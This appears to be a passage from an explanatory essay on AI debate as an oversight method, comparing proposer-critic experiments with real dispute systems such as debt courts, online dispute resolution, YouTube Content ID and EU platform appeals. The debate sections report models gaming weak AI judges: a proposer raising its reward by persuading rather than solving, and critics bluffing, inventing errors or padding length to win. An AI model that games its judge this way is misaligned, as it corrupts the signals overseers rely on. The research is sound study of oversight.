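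Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a protocol in which Bob does not have to find the flaw:

1. Alice splits her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob estimates the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim, until they reach one small enough for human judgment to settle.

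Alice earns reward by correctly identifying the direction of Bob's errors. Suppose she presents ten ranges, one of her statements is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each statement a probability of 0.9. If Alice says that one of these estimates is too low, she gains 0.1 if the statement is true and loses 0.9 if it is false, for an average of

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Confusing Bob therefore earns her nothing.

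The protocol has two guarantees, which put Alice and Bob in a particular order:

- Completeness: there is a strategy for an honest Alice that earns a minimum reward against every Bob, however much computing power he has.
- Soundness: for every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob with somewhat more computing power who limits what she can gain by answering incorrectly.

An honest Alice can safely commit first because her strategy works against any Bob. Only the soundness guarantee depends on the order. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct Bob by repeatedly using Alice's strategy to search for errors in his estimates and correcting each one she could exploit. This only works once Alice's strategy is fixed. If Bob committed first, Alice might choose a different strategy that finds errors the old one could not.

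Honest arguments also need to be stable, meaning that small errors in Bob's estimates have only a small effect on the conclusion. An argument that fails if any one of its many steps is slightly doubtful can lose even when it is correct. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability. The computation Bob needs also grows quickly with the number of subclaims, *q*, because it includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), which is 64 for two subclaims but more than a billion for ten. Alice would therefore have to split her claim into only a few parts at a time.

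Letting Alice lead is consistent with the earlier theorems in which the verifier leads. Alice and Bob both argue before a judge, and the rules for scoring them are set before either commits, so the judge still goes first, followed by Alice and then Bob.

### From equilibrium to trained models

These theorems describe players who have reached equilibrium, and nobody can guarantee that training will get them there. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they have no such guarantee for neural networks. Anil and colleagues warn that a system used before it reaches equilibrium could behave unexpectedly. The soundness proof for prover-estimator debate shows that a suitable Bob exists, but the procedure that constructs him needs the true answers, so developers cannot use it to train him.

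A Stackelberg leader chooses the rule that will work best after its opponent has adapted to it. Kirchner and colleagues' method trains the verifier first in each round, but the verifier learns from the provers of earlier rounds, so it is not fully a leader. Adding each round's attacks to the training data may bring it closer to the rule a leader would choose, but it is still reacting to past provers.

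Hammond and Adam-Day describe a more direct method, training the follower faster than the leader and adjusting the leader's updates for the follower's expected response. They did not use these methods in their experiments, and calculating the exact adjustment requires too much computation for large models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend a simpler approach, giving Bob several updates for each of Alice's. This is more promising in their game than in general, because one player's gain is the other's loss. Once Bob has found his best reply, a small change in it has almost no effect on either player's payoff, so Alice loses little by ignoring how he will adjust.

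A published judge that no longer changes is a leader, even if its designers never thought of it as one, because the parties can adapt to a rule that is already fixed. Leading is an advantage only if the judge's rule still works after they have adapted. Anil and colleagues tested this with small neural networks. A verifier had to determine the colour of a plus sign in an image but could see only parts of the image, and a prover could suggest where to look. The researchers trained one verifier in the adversarial game and another with a fully cooperative prover, then froze both and optimised new messages to fool them.

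The verifier from the game rejected about 99% or more of false claims, while the one trained with a cooperative prover accepted all of them. Both accepted every true claim, so a test using only true claims would have found no difference. The figures for the game come from the best of four training runs, so they show the method's potential more than its typical performance.

A dispute platform could make the same mistake by testing its AI judge only on statements that people wrote without that judge in mind. High accuracy on those statements would be weak evidence of how well the judge handles statements written to persuade it, especially by a party who has been able to rehearse. Keeping the judge's decision rule secret would help only until the parties could infer it from past verdicts.

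Constantly retraining the judge on recent cases would create a different risk, because the judge would become the follower. If builders stopped submitting photographs, the judge might learn to give a missing photograph little weight. A builder with one case has almost no influence on what the judge learns, so it would do best to treat the judge's current rule as fixed. A company with thousands of cases could withhold photographs in all of them and benefit from the resulting doubt about what a missing photograph means.

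## Making a claim and criticising it as unequal roles

In many oversight protocols, one model proposes an answer, another criticises it, and a judge accepts or rejects it. These roles would be unequal even if both sides had the same number of turns. The proposer chooses the claim but then has to defend all of it, while the critic can pick which part to attack and may need only one flaw. A builder who claims $8,000 for a bathroom has to be right about the contract, the work and the arithmetic, but the homeowner can write only about the leaking shower. The critic also replies to a finished text, so it usually has the advantage of a later turn.

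Developers have practical reasons for having one side make a claim and the other criticise it. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report that they first let both debaters propose answers. They dropped this design because debaters scored only on their own answers had no incentive to engage with each other. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tried a simpler symmetrical method in a preliminary experiment without debate, in which the judge compared two solutions and rewarded the better one. The model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge read one solution at a time.

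### Two kinds of mistake in 100 answers

A judge can err by accepting a wrong answer (a *false acceptance*), which benefits the proposer, or by rejecting a right one (a *false rejection*), which benefits a critic who attacked it.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* counts both. In one of its experiments, Qwen3.5-122B, as the proposer, wrote solutions to programming problems, and the smaller Qwen3.5-35B judged whether each solution was correct. The proposer either defended its solution alone or faced a critic that could agree or disagree with it. Qwen3.5-122B also played the critic. The table shows the results per 100 answers. The study reports the two error rates, and the other figures are calculated from those rates and the proposer's accuracy of 73.7%.

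| | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer alone | 70.2 | 3.5 | 16.0 | 10.3 |
| Proposer and critic | 70.3 | 3.4 | 8.7 | 17.6 |

The critic nearly halved the false acceptances and left the false rejections almost unchanged. The judge's total errors fell from 19.5 to 12.1.

### When a critic helps the judge

The same study tested five combinations of a strong model and a weaker judge, three on programming problems and two on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from example grids. In three of the five, the critic reduced false acceptances by 7.3 to 10.0 per 100 answers, while false rejections stayed about the same. It made no clear difference in the other two.

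The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The next table shows the errors per 100 answers made by the judge when it read only the proposed answer, by the critic, and by the judge after a full debate.

| Strong model and judge | Judge reading the answer alone | Critic | Judge after the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 24.2 | 9.1 | 8.3 |
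| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 37.0 | 21.9 | 19.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 21.7 | 10.7 | 12.1 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 16.7 | 20.3 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 25.1 | 23.7 | 22.4 |

The judge ended up about as accurate as the critic in the first three rows, and the critic had little or nothing to add in the last two.

The judge also had to check what the critic wrote. A separate model reviewed a sample of correct verdicts for signs that the judge had done its own checking. It found them in 67% to 82% of gpt-oss-20B's verdicts without a critic and in 16% to 31% with one. In one debate, the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when the input was zero, and the judge wrongly replied that the program handled zero as a special case. Poor critics and unchecked criticism occurred in the same two combinations, so the study cannot show which caused the failure.

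Even the judges that benefited may have relied heavily on the critic's opinion. Elasky and colleagues report that Qwen3.5-35B's recall, the rate at which it classified answers correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of the drop occurred because critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, but the researchers still think that much of the judge's behaviour was rubber-stamping the critic's opinion.

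Comparing debate only with a proposer that defends its own answer can also make the critic seem more useful than it is. In a later test on mathematics, gpt-oss-20B had a macro-F1 score (explained below) of 0.750 after reading only the answer, 0.682 after reading the proposer's defence and 0.746 after a debate. The critic undid the harm from the proposer's defence, but debate did no better than showing the answer alone. The larger Qwen models scored higher after a debate than under either alternative.

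### The argument over F1 and accuracy

The study's main measure was *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to how well the judge handles right answers and wrong ones. For each kind of answer,

F1 = 2 × correct verdicts of that kind / (2 × correct verdicts of that kind + all errors),

and macro-F1 is the average of the two. In the table of 100 answers, the proposer-only figures are 140.4/159.9 = 0.88 for right answers and 20.6/40.1 = 0.51 for wrong ones, an average of 0.70. With a critic, the average is 0.83. Accuracy rises less, from 80.5% to 87.9%.

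A commenter on the authors' post objected that macro-F1 favours judges that accept and reject about equally often. Suppose half of all answers are right and two judges guess at random. The one that accepts 50% of answers scores 0.50, while the one that accepts 90% scores about 0.40. Because judges tend to agree with a proposer who faces no opponent, debate could raise the score just by making them accept fewer answers, even if they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

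Elasky and colleagues replied that accuracy has the opposite problem. On the puzzles, a judge that always agreed with Opus 4.6 would be 60.8% accurate without ever catching a mistake, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.378. They also calculated that random judges that accepted answers to the programming problems as often as the real judges did would score 0.498 with a critic and 0.487 without, a difference of 0.011, compared with the 0.14 they observed.

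Their last check used *Youden's J*, which is zero for any judge that guesses, however often it accepts:

*J* = share of right answers accepted + share of wrong answers rejected − 1.

In the table of 100 answers, *J* rises from 0.34 to 0.62. With the mathematics tests included, debate improved macro-F1 in five of eight combinations. In the same five, it significantly improved *J* and raised accuracy by 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points. The improvement therefore does not depend on the choice of measure, though macro-F1 makes it look larger.

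The advantage of debate depended on the judge's instructions. A simpler prompt improved the judge's performance without a critic, which reduced debate's macro-F1 advantage on the programming problems from 14.0 points to 7.3. When Qwen3.5-122B also served as the judge, the advantage under the simpler prompt was only 1.9 points and no longer statistically significant.

The commenter also objected that the experiment was not really adversarial because the critic was free to agree, and the authors accepted this description. A critic that gains nothing by rejecting has little reason to invent flaws, so the low rate of false rejections might not hold for a critic whose reward depends on winning.

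### Training a proposer and a critic as opponents

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues rewarded the critic for winning mathematics debates, in which Alice (the proposer) and Bob (the critic) competed for the judge's votes. A model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family played both, and the frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge model solved about 66% of the problems correctly on its own. The players' model started slightly below that accuracy and soon passed it.

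The study compared training with Alice alone, training with a critic who had the last word, and training in which a program checked Alice's final answer against the known solution. The third gives a rough upper limit, because there is no judge to mislead.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads Alice's solution | 72.6% |
| Judge reads Alice's solution and Bob's critique | 74.7% |
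| Program checks the answer | 77.3% |

Adding a critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge-only result and the verified one:

(74.74 − 72.63)/(77.30 − 72.63) = 0.45.

The gain at the peak is only about two percentage points. The reported 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak is too high, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, because the calculation treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The calculation pooled three training runs without a critic and four with one.

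More importantly, when Alice trained alone, her accuracy fell after its peak while her reward kept rising, because she learned to influence the judge instead of solving the problems. Her accuracy stayed near its peak when Bob was present. A developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training Alice alone.

To track the judge's reliability, the study used the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, which is 1 when every verdict is correct and 0 when verdicts are unrelated to the truth. If *a* is the number of right answers accepted, *b* right answers rejected, *c* wrong answers accepted and *d* wrong answers rejected, the coefficient is

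(*ad* − *bc*)/√((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)).

For the programming results in the table of 100 answers, the coefficient would be 0.44 without a critic and 0.67 with one. In the mathematics experiment, it fell steadily when Alice trained alone but stayed stable for much longer when Bob took part.

### What a rebuttal adds

Kenton and colleagues also trained a version in which Alice answered Bob's critique. In preliminary tests with the standard judge, they found no advantage from this extra turn. They then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words, so that it would struggle to solve the problems on its own.

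With this weaker judge, verdicts stayed most reliable when Alice could rebut Bob, less so when Bob spoke last, and least when Alice spoke alone. Alice's accuracy followed the same order. Training with the weak judge and a rebuttal led to nearly the same accuracy as training with the standard judge and no rebuttal. The rebuttal therefore made up for much of the judge's weakness, but it gave Alice both more text and the last word, and the experiment did not separate their effects.

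Transcripts show why Alice's reply might matter. When she could not reply, Bob often bluffed, for example by claiming that she had misread the problem, and he easily persuaded the weak judge. When she could reply, both players still used aggressive language, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics.

This is compatible with the finding in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that rebuttals hardly changed verdicts. The models in that study did not train on the debates, and their critics could agree with a right answer. Rebuttals matter more when training has taught the critic to attack everything.

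### Instructions against rewards

Bob's default instructions told him to act as an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions and criticises only serious flaws. He often conceded early in training, but rarely did by the end. A different prompt, which asked for the strongest possible evidence against Alice, led to the same behaviour. Bob would have lost his reward if a concession persuaded the judge, and the reward influenced his behaviour more than the instruction did.

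The same pressure improved Alice's behaviour. When the researchers instructed her to give wrong answers, her accuracy started very low but rose during training to about its usual peak. Kenton and colleagues suggest that solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a mistake. But when the researchers told Bob to mislead the weaker judge, he kept inventing errors, and the judge kept believing him. Alice's accuracy still improved about as much as it did against an ordinary Bob.

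Bob may struggle more with persuading the judge than with the mathematics. In a separate experiment, the researchers froze Alice and gave Bob a reward based on the true answers. He learned to classify her solutions reasonably well, but learned only slowly to convince the judge of the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy or its initial views too hard to change.

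### Word limits

In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer text. In a post about the study, Kenton and colleagues add that Alice's accuracy collapsed. When the judge rejects nearly everything, she has little reason to give a right answer rather than a wrong one.

The main experiments therefore limited Bob to 50, 100 or 150 words. The prompt stated the limit, and Bob lost reward in proportion to how far he exceeded it. Alice's rebuttals had a limit too, but her original solutions did not. Neither player's hidden reasoning counted towards the limits, so Bob could study a solution for as long as before but had fewer words to attack it with.

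All three limits kept the game stable, with similar accuracy. At 150 words, Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, though Alice's accuracy held up. However, a short critique may leave out the explanation a judge needs to recognise a subtle error. The study did not measure how many valid criticisms were lost this way. Its authors believe that a critic will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain it, and that the 150-word limit is worth replacing if a better restriction can be found.

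### Better answers from worse verdicts

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, who also trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. In that experiment, the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the judge became less reliable, but the proposer's accuracy still increased.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the difficulty of the problems. Wells and colleagues used Qwen3-30B-A3B, which could already solve most of the problems before training, so they limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Easy problems give an opposing critic few chances to win honestly. If 95 of 100 answers are right, the critic can win at most five times by finding real mistakes, and every other win requires a correct answer to be rejected.

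A proposer can still learn from a judge that rejects almost everything, as long as the judge gives right answers slightly higher scores than wrong ones. The invented scores below are a judge's estimates of the chance that each of two solutions is right.

| Solution | Judge's score alone | After an honest critique | After a harsh critique of everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
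| Wrong but persuasive | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

Without a critic, training would favour the wrong solution, but either critique would reverse the ranking. After the harsh critique, the judge would wrongly reject the right solution along with the wrong one, but the right one would still earn more reward. If the critic pushed both scores to zero, that difference in reward would disappear.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied this relationship in 2026 by selecting among many answers instead of training a model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each, and some tests added 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge scored the results. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the proposer drew *n* solutions and used the one with the highest score. With *N* solutions ranked from worst to best, the chance of using the one at rank *i*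 is

(*i*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*i* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above *i*, and the second removes the cases where every draw ranks below it. A larger *n* represents stronger pressure to win. The critic could optimise in the same way, choosing the critique that most lowered the proposer's score.

Without a critic, pressure to satisfy the judge raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy on programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Adding a critic lowered the win rate and raised accuracy. A rebuttal helped further on these problems and on ARC-AGI puzzles, but it reduced accuracy on proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. On those proofs, letting the proposer think longer worked better than debate.

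Choosing the critic's most damaging critiques made no significant difference to the proposer's accuracy. This seems to conflict with preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues, in which debate against an untrained critic was no better than training Alice alone. But Arcadia's main test used only 28 questions and could not detect small effects. Selecting the best of ten critiques is also much weaker than training, and it does not let a critic carry a successful tactic from one question to the next. An untrained critic may be enough until the proposer has learned to defeat it.

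### Which mistakes training spreads

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* treats false acceptances as the more serious error, because they teach a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while false rejections only withhold reward from good answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) found a setting where false rejections did more lasting damage.

The researchers trained small models to answer factual questions or reply "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model generally memorised it for that question, and its answers to other questions changed little. When a judge rejected correct answers, the effect could spread to a whole category of questions. Among 750 training questions, Llama-3.1-8B correctly named twelve capitals of former states, such as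 the Roman Republic, and a strict judge rejected eleven of these answers. After training, the model was tested on former-state capitals that it had previously known but had not been trained on, and it replied "I don't know" for 98% of them. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital in 94% of these cases.

Yue and Vance confirmed the cause by changing only the twelve verdicts. With a grader that accepted as many answers as the answer key did, the model refused 5% of the questions about capitals when all twelve verdicts were favourable and 90% when all were unfavourable. The loss did not show up in overall accuracy or in the rate of "I don't know" answers.

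These experiments had no critic, and the model had to answer every question, so it could not have learned to refuse. The results still suggest that a critic could do considerable harm by persuading a judge to consistently reject one kind of right answer, even if the critic won unfairly only a few times overall. The effects of some false acceptances also spread. When a grader rewarded long answers, the model gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. A proposer that wins through style can therefore learn to use that style on other questions.

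### Equal wins or deserved wins

How often a proposer beats a critic should depend on how often the proposer is right, so even equally skilled sides need not each win half the time. In the programming experiment, a perfect judge would give the proposer 73.7 wins in 100 and an opposing critic 26.3. To give each side 50, the judge would have to reject at least 23.7 right answers. A judge that tossed a coin would also produce equal wins, but half its verdicts would be wrong.

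A better standard is whether the correct side wins, which requires measuring both how often the judge accepts right answers and how often it rejects wrong ones. With a critic, the judge in that experiment accepted 95% of right answers and rejected 67% of wrong ones. Most of the remaining unfairness favoured the proposer, because the judge was much more likely to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one, even though the critic had seen the answer before taking a position.

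Unequal win rates can still be a sign of bad judging. If 70 of 100 answers are right and the critic wins 95 times, at least 65 of those wins are against right answers. But a critic that loses every case may have done nothing wrong. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) proves that in the worst case a critic loses every round whatever it does, because the proposer may always give the right answer with arguments that no reply can defeat. Every strategy does equally badly in that case, so worst-case losses cannot distinguish good critics from bad ones. The paper shows that minimising *regret*, which compares a player's losses with what a better strategy could have achieved, can keep the judge's mistakes low where minimising losses does not.

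How much unfairness to the proposer is tolerable depends on what happens after the verdict. Kenton and colleagues use only Alice's first answer when the model is deployed, and discard the rest of the debate. They compare Bob to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts, and suggest that his advantage may mean the debate is "working as intended", because it forces Alice to write a solution that survives any attack. But a builder whose valid invoice fails such a test loses $8,000, which is unfair however good the homeowner is at finding objections.

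Checking whether the correct side wins also requires a reliable record of what was correct. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes earlier work on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, in which judges appeared to accept 90% of wrong programs after a debate, compared with 30% when they read only the answer. The paper attributes the increase to faulty tests and unclear task descriptions. An automated review of all 1,140 tasks flagged problems in 57% of them, and some of the programs counted as wrong had done exactly what the task asked.

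## The right to start a dispute

In the debate experiments, the researchers send every answer to the judge. Outside the laboratory, somebody has to bring the case, and many cases end before anyone weighs the two sides.

Suppose the builder brings a claim against the homeowner over the $8,000 invoice. The builder can frame the case as an unpaid debt, spend months collecting photographs, and file in the week the homeowner goes abroad. If the law and the contract allow a choice, the builder also chooses where to file, perhaps in a small claims court or on an online platform.

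Filing also changes who must act to avoid losing. Until the builder files, the homeowner can keep the $8,000 by doing nothing. Once the builder files, a homeowner who doesn't respond risks a *default*, a decision against a party because it did not respond.

### How silence becomes defeat

Suppose an automated system makes 1,000 claims and 200 of them are wrong. Only 10% of the wrongly targeted people respond, and a judge who never errs hears their cases. The judge corrects 20 mistakes, and the other 180 stand.

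If *r* is the share of wrongly targeted people who respond and *e* is the judge's error rate in their cases, then

wrong outcomes = 200(1 − *r*) + 200*re*.

With *r* at 10%, a judge who tossed a coin would leave 190 wrong outcomes, ten more than the perfect judge. Doubling the response rate to 20% while keeping the coin toss would reduce that to 180, the same number the perfect judge would leave at 10%. When most people stay silent, the judge's accuracy has little effect on the total.

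The system's own records could make it look accurate. Suppose ten of the 800 people with valid claims against them also respond, and lose. The operator would then report that people disputed only 3% of claims and won two thirds of those disputes. But it would report the same figures if only 20 claims had been wrong and everyone affected had responded. Dispute rates and success rates cannot show how many wrong claims went unchallenged.

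### Debt cases with one side present

Debt collection in American courts comes close to this example, because a few companies file many cases. Debt Collection Lab's *How State Policies Affect Court Judgments in Debt Collection Lawsuits* reports that fewer than 1% of plaintiffs filed more than half of the lawsuits in three of the four jurisdictions it studied. Debt buyers are companies that buy unpaid debts and collect them. In Philadelphia, over half of the 2018 cases brought by the three largest debt buyers ended in default judgments, according to Temple Law School's *Six Practical Ways Courts Can Reduce Default Judgments in Debt Collection Cases* (2023). Defendants can ask the court to reopen such a judgment, but only about 1% do.

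Some of these defendants owed the money and had no defence, so the default rate does not measure how many judgments were wrong. Others may have had a good defence that cost too much to present. A defendant who would lose a day's pay to contest a few hundred dollars might reasonably decide not to go to court.

Courts adopted online dispute resolution partly to make responding cheaper. The Markup's *Can Chatrooms Replace Courtrooms?* describes the usual procedure. The plaintiff logs in and enters the amount in dispute, a summary of what happened and the other party's contact details. The defendant then receives an email or letter asking them to register. If both parties register, they negotiate in a chatroom, often with the option of a mediator. Cases that do not settle usually return to the ordinary court process.

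The defendant's chance to respond therefore depends on an email address that the plaintiff supplies. A manager at Michigan's Office of Dispute Resolution told The Markup that about 65% of eligible cases never enter the online process because the second party does not register, often for lack of a correct email address. Some plaintiffs had made up an address.

The table shows how many cases settled in five programmes. The Texas figures come from an evaluation summarised by Resolution Systems Institute and the others from The Markup. For Texas and Michigan, the last column is the participation rate multiplied by the settlement rate among cases where both sides took part.

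| Programme | Cases in which both sides took part | Settled, as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, statewide | At most 35% | At most 19% |
| Collin County, Texas | 24% | About 18% |
| Florida's Ninth Circuit, small claims | 21% | 5% |
| New Mexico, statewide | Not reported | 2.4% |
| Stanislaus County, California | Not reported | 0.3% |

Cases often settled when both sides took part. In Collin County, 73% of such cases ended without a trial, about the same share as when in-person mediation was available. In Michigan, 54% settled, compared with 70% to 75% in mediation. Low participation was the main reason that few cases settled overall in both places. Florida's Eighteenth Circuit settled a larger share of its cases than any programme in the table, roughly 40% of the 1,800 it referred in 2021.

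In most of these systems, a defendant who ignores the invitation still gets a hearing. Utah removed that protection, even though its procedure was meant to make responding easier. The Markup reports that defendants there have 14 days from the mailed notice to log in, and that the court can enter a default judgment if they don't. In at least one Utah courthouse, the change coincided with an increase in default judgments, which benefited payday lenders.

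The National Consumer Law Center, an American advocacy organisation, raised several of these problems in *Consumer Protection and Court-Sponsored Online Dispute Resolution in Collection Lawsuits* (2023). Notices are hard to understand and sometimes never arrive. Many courts do not require plaintiffs to file basic information about the debt, so a person whose debt has been sold may not recognise the company suing them. People who log in can end up alone in an unsupervised chatroom with an experienced collection lawyer. In negotiations before a lawsuit, the creditor may also learn things it can use if it later sues. Of the 14 programmes on the organisation's June 2023 list, eight were mandatory for at least some parties.

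### The Franklin County comparison

The most cited success is the Franklin County Municipal Court in Columbus, Ohio, which began offering voluntary online negotiation in October 2016 for lawsuits over unpaid city income tax. The right to initiate is divided in an unusual way, because the city starts the lawsuit but the defendant starts the negotiation. The defendant can open by offering a discounted lump sum, proposing a payment plan or disputing the amount.

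In the Pew Charitable Trusts interview *Online Dispute Resolution Can Make Local Courts More Efficient*, University of Michigan law professor J.J. Prescott said that 76% of the court's online small claims cases ended in agreement, compared with 42% of similar cases handled offline. Prescott co-founded the company that makes the platform.

Those figures compare people who chose to negotiate online with people who did not. A defendant who reads the summons, visits a website and proposes a payment plan was probably less likely to default in the first place. Prescott and Sanchez (2020) warn about this in *Platform Procedure*. In their data on tax cases filed after the launch and closed by November 2017, 20 of the 90 defendants who used the platform defaulted (22%), compared with 713 of the 1,526 who did not use it (47%).

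To avoid this problem, Prescott and Sanchez compared all the tax cases, whether or not the defendant went online, with other small claims that could not use the platform. The default rates below are calculated from their counts of closed cases.

| | Filed before the launch | Filed after the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Tax cases, eligible for the platform | 48.8% | 45.4% |
| Other small claims, not eligible | 46.7% | 46.7% |

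Defaults fell by about 3.5 percentage points in the eligible cases and did not change in the others. When the comparison includes everyone who could have used the platform, the improvement is modest, much smaller than the 25-point gap between users and non-users.

Prescott and Sanchez's preferred estimates are larger. The drop was 14.4 points when they adjusted for the month and year of filing and for separate trends in the two groups. It was 8.8 points when they also adjusted for the defendant's gender, type and neighbourhood income, which meant leaving out about a fifth of the cases. Both estimates depend on an assumption about the trend in each group's default rate before the platform arrived, and the researchers had less than ten months of earlier data to judge it from.

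Only 134 of the 2,205 eligible defendants used the platform, which makes a large effect harder to explain. Among the closed cases, 70 users avoided a default. Even if all of them would otherwise have defaulted, that would account for only 4.3 points of the effect. Prescott and Sanchez call this puzzling and suggest that the platform may have relieved crowding at the court, or that the postcard advertising it, which the court enclosed with every summons, may have made people more willing to respond.

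*Online Dispute Resolution of Low-Level Court Proceedings* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2023) gives the postcard explanation some indirect support. The researchers planned two randomised trials comparing online resolution with none, but could not arrange either, so they randomised information and reminders instead. One of these trials enrolled only one participant in several months. In the other, postcards did not lead more people to use the platform, but where a platform existed, reminders were unusually effective at getting people to resolve their traffic citations, whether online or not. If the same happened in Columbus, much of the benefit came from telling defendants that they could respond.

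### Copyright claims on YouTube

Only approved rightsholders can use YouTube's Content ID to make claims on videos. A record label or film studio supplies reference files and chooses in advance whether to block matching videos, collect their advertising revenue or just track their views. The software then scans each upload and automatically makes a claim when it finds a match.

TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reports that 7,626 rightsholders had access that year and 4,454 used it. Those active users accounted for more than 99% of all copyright actions on the site. Uploaders cannot open a case of their own, but they can contest a claim. YouTube describes the procedure as follows:

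1. If the uploader does nothing, the claim stands.
2. If the uploader disputes it, the claimant has 30 days to release or reinstate the claim. If the claimant does nothing, the claim ends.
3. If the claimant reinstates it, the uploader can appeal. The claimant then has seven days to release the claim or file a formal removal request, and again loses by doing nothing.
4. If YouTube removes the video, the uploader can send a counter-notification. A claimant who wants to keep the video down then has ten business days to show that it has gone to court.

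Staying silent therefore harms the uploader at first, and then the claimant once the uploader disputes the claim. But in step 2 the claimant, rather than a neutral person, rules on the objection to its own claim. Persisting also becomes riskier for the uploader, since a successful removal request puts a strike on the channel.

The next table converts YouTube's counts for the second half of 2023 into rates per million claims.

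| What happened | Per million claims |
|---|---|
| Uploader did not challenge the claim | 995,793 |
| Uploader disputed the claim | 4,114 |
| Dispute succeeded | 2,731 |
| Dispute failed | 1,383 |
| Uploader appealed after a failed dispute | 83 |
| Uploader skipped the dispute and went straight to appeal | 93 |
| Appeal succeeded, by either route | 96 |
| Uploader sent a counter-notification after a failed appeal | 3 |

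About 94% of uploaders who lost a dispute did not appeal, although more than half of appeals succeeded. In 2025, uploaders disputed 0.51% of 2.5 billion claims and won 67.42% of those disputes. Multiplying the two rates shows that disputes reversed 0.34% of all claims, or about 8.7 million.

A reversal does not always mean that the claim was wrong, because many uploaders may have won by default. *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 29 disputes in which the rightsholder approved eight and let the other 21 expire. But uploaders may also have left many wrong claims undisputed because their videos earned too little to be worth the trouble.

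Arnórsson and colleagues tested the system without relying on disputes, by uploading music whose copyright status they knew and recording which videos received a claim. According to their preliminary draft, the matching software was largely accurate, but nearly half of the uploads that should not have received a claim got one. Incomplete or unverified information from rightsholders often caused these errors. For example, YouTube does not require rightsholders to enter a date when the copyright expires, so a claim can continue after the copyright has expired. The system also flagged about 90% of the protected works represented by major labels, but only about 50% of other protected works.

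The share of all Content ID claims that are wrong could still be far below half. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 uploads with music should receive no claim, and the system flags 25 of them. If it also flags 90% of the other 950, it makes 880 claims, of which 25, or 2.8%, are wrong. The figure of 50 in 1,000 is invented, but the example shows that the error rate could be eight times the 0.34% reversal rate.

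YouTube limits access to Content ID because one bad reference file can affect thousands of videos. Its webform for removal requests, which anyone can use, shows the risk of wider access. In 2025, YouTube judged more than 6% of webform requests to be likely false claims of ownership, and uploaders contested 9.9% of the removals. Restricting who may start a case seems to reduce abuse, but small rightsholders must then work through an intermediary, usually for a fee or a share of the revenue.

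A wrong claim can do harm even if the claimant later withdraws it. IBTimes UK's *AI Music Company Running 500 YouTube Channels Gets a Real Musician's Original* (2026) reports that a claim by Media Nov Records took down Samantha Shokin's recording of "Bre Petrunko", a Bulgarian folk song in the public domain. The recording was offline until the company withdrew the claim.

### Users against platforms in the European Union

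Under Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act, only users, the weaker side, can start a dispute. They can take a social media platform's decision to an independent dispute body, usually without charge, and the platform pays for the procedure. In most of these disputes, the platform has still moved first by removing a post, suspending an account or refusing to act on a report.

Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified bodies, asks the platform for the disputed content once it has accepted a case. If nothing arrives within 30 days, it may decide for the user by default. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives these results for April 2025 to March 2026:

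| Decision | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| For the user by default, because the platform sent no content | 7,378 | 72% |
| For the user after review | 1,714 | 17% |
| For the platform after review | 1,193 | 12% |

Users won 88% of all decisions but only 59% of those in which the centre saw the content. The difference was greatest for suspended accounts. The centre accepted more than 5,000 of these cases but received the content and reached a decision in fewer than 150. It overturned only 35% of those suspensions.

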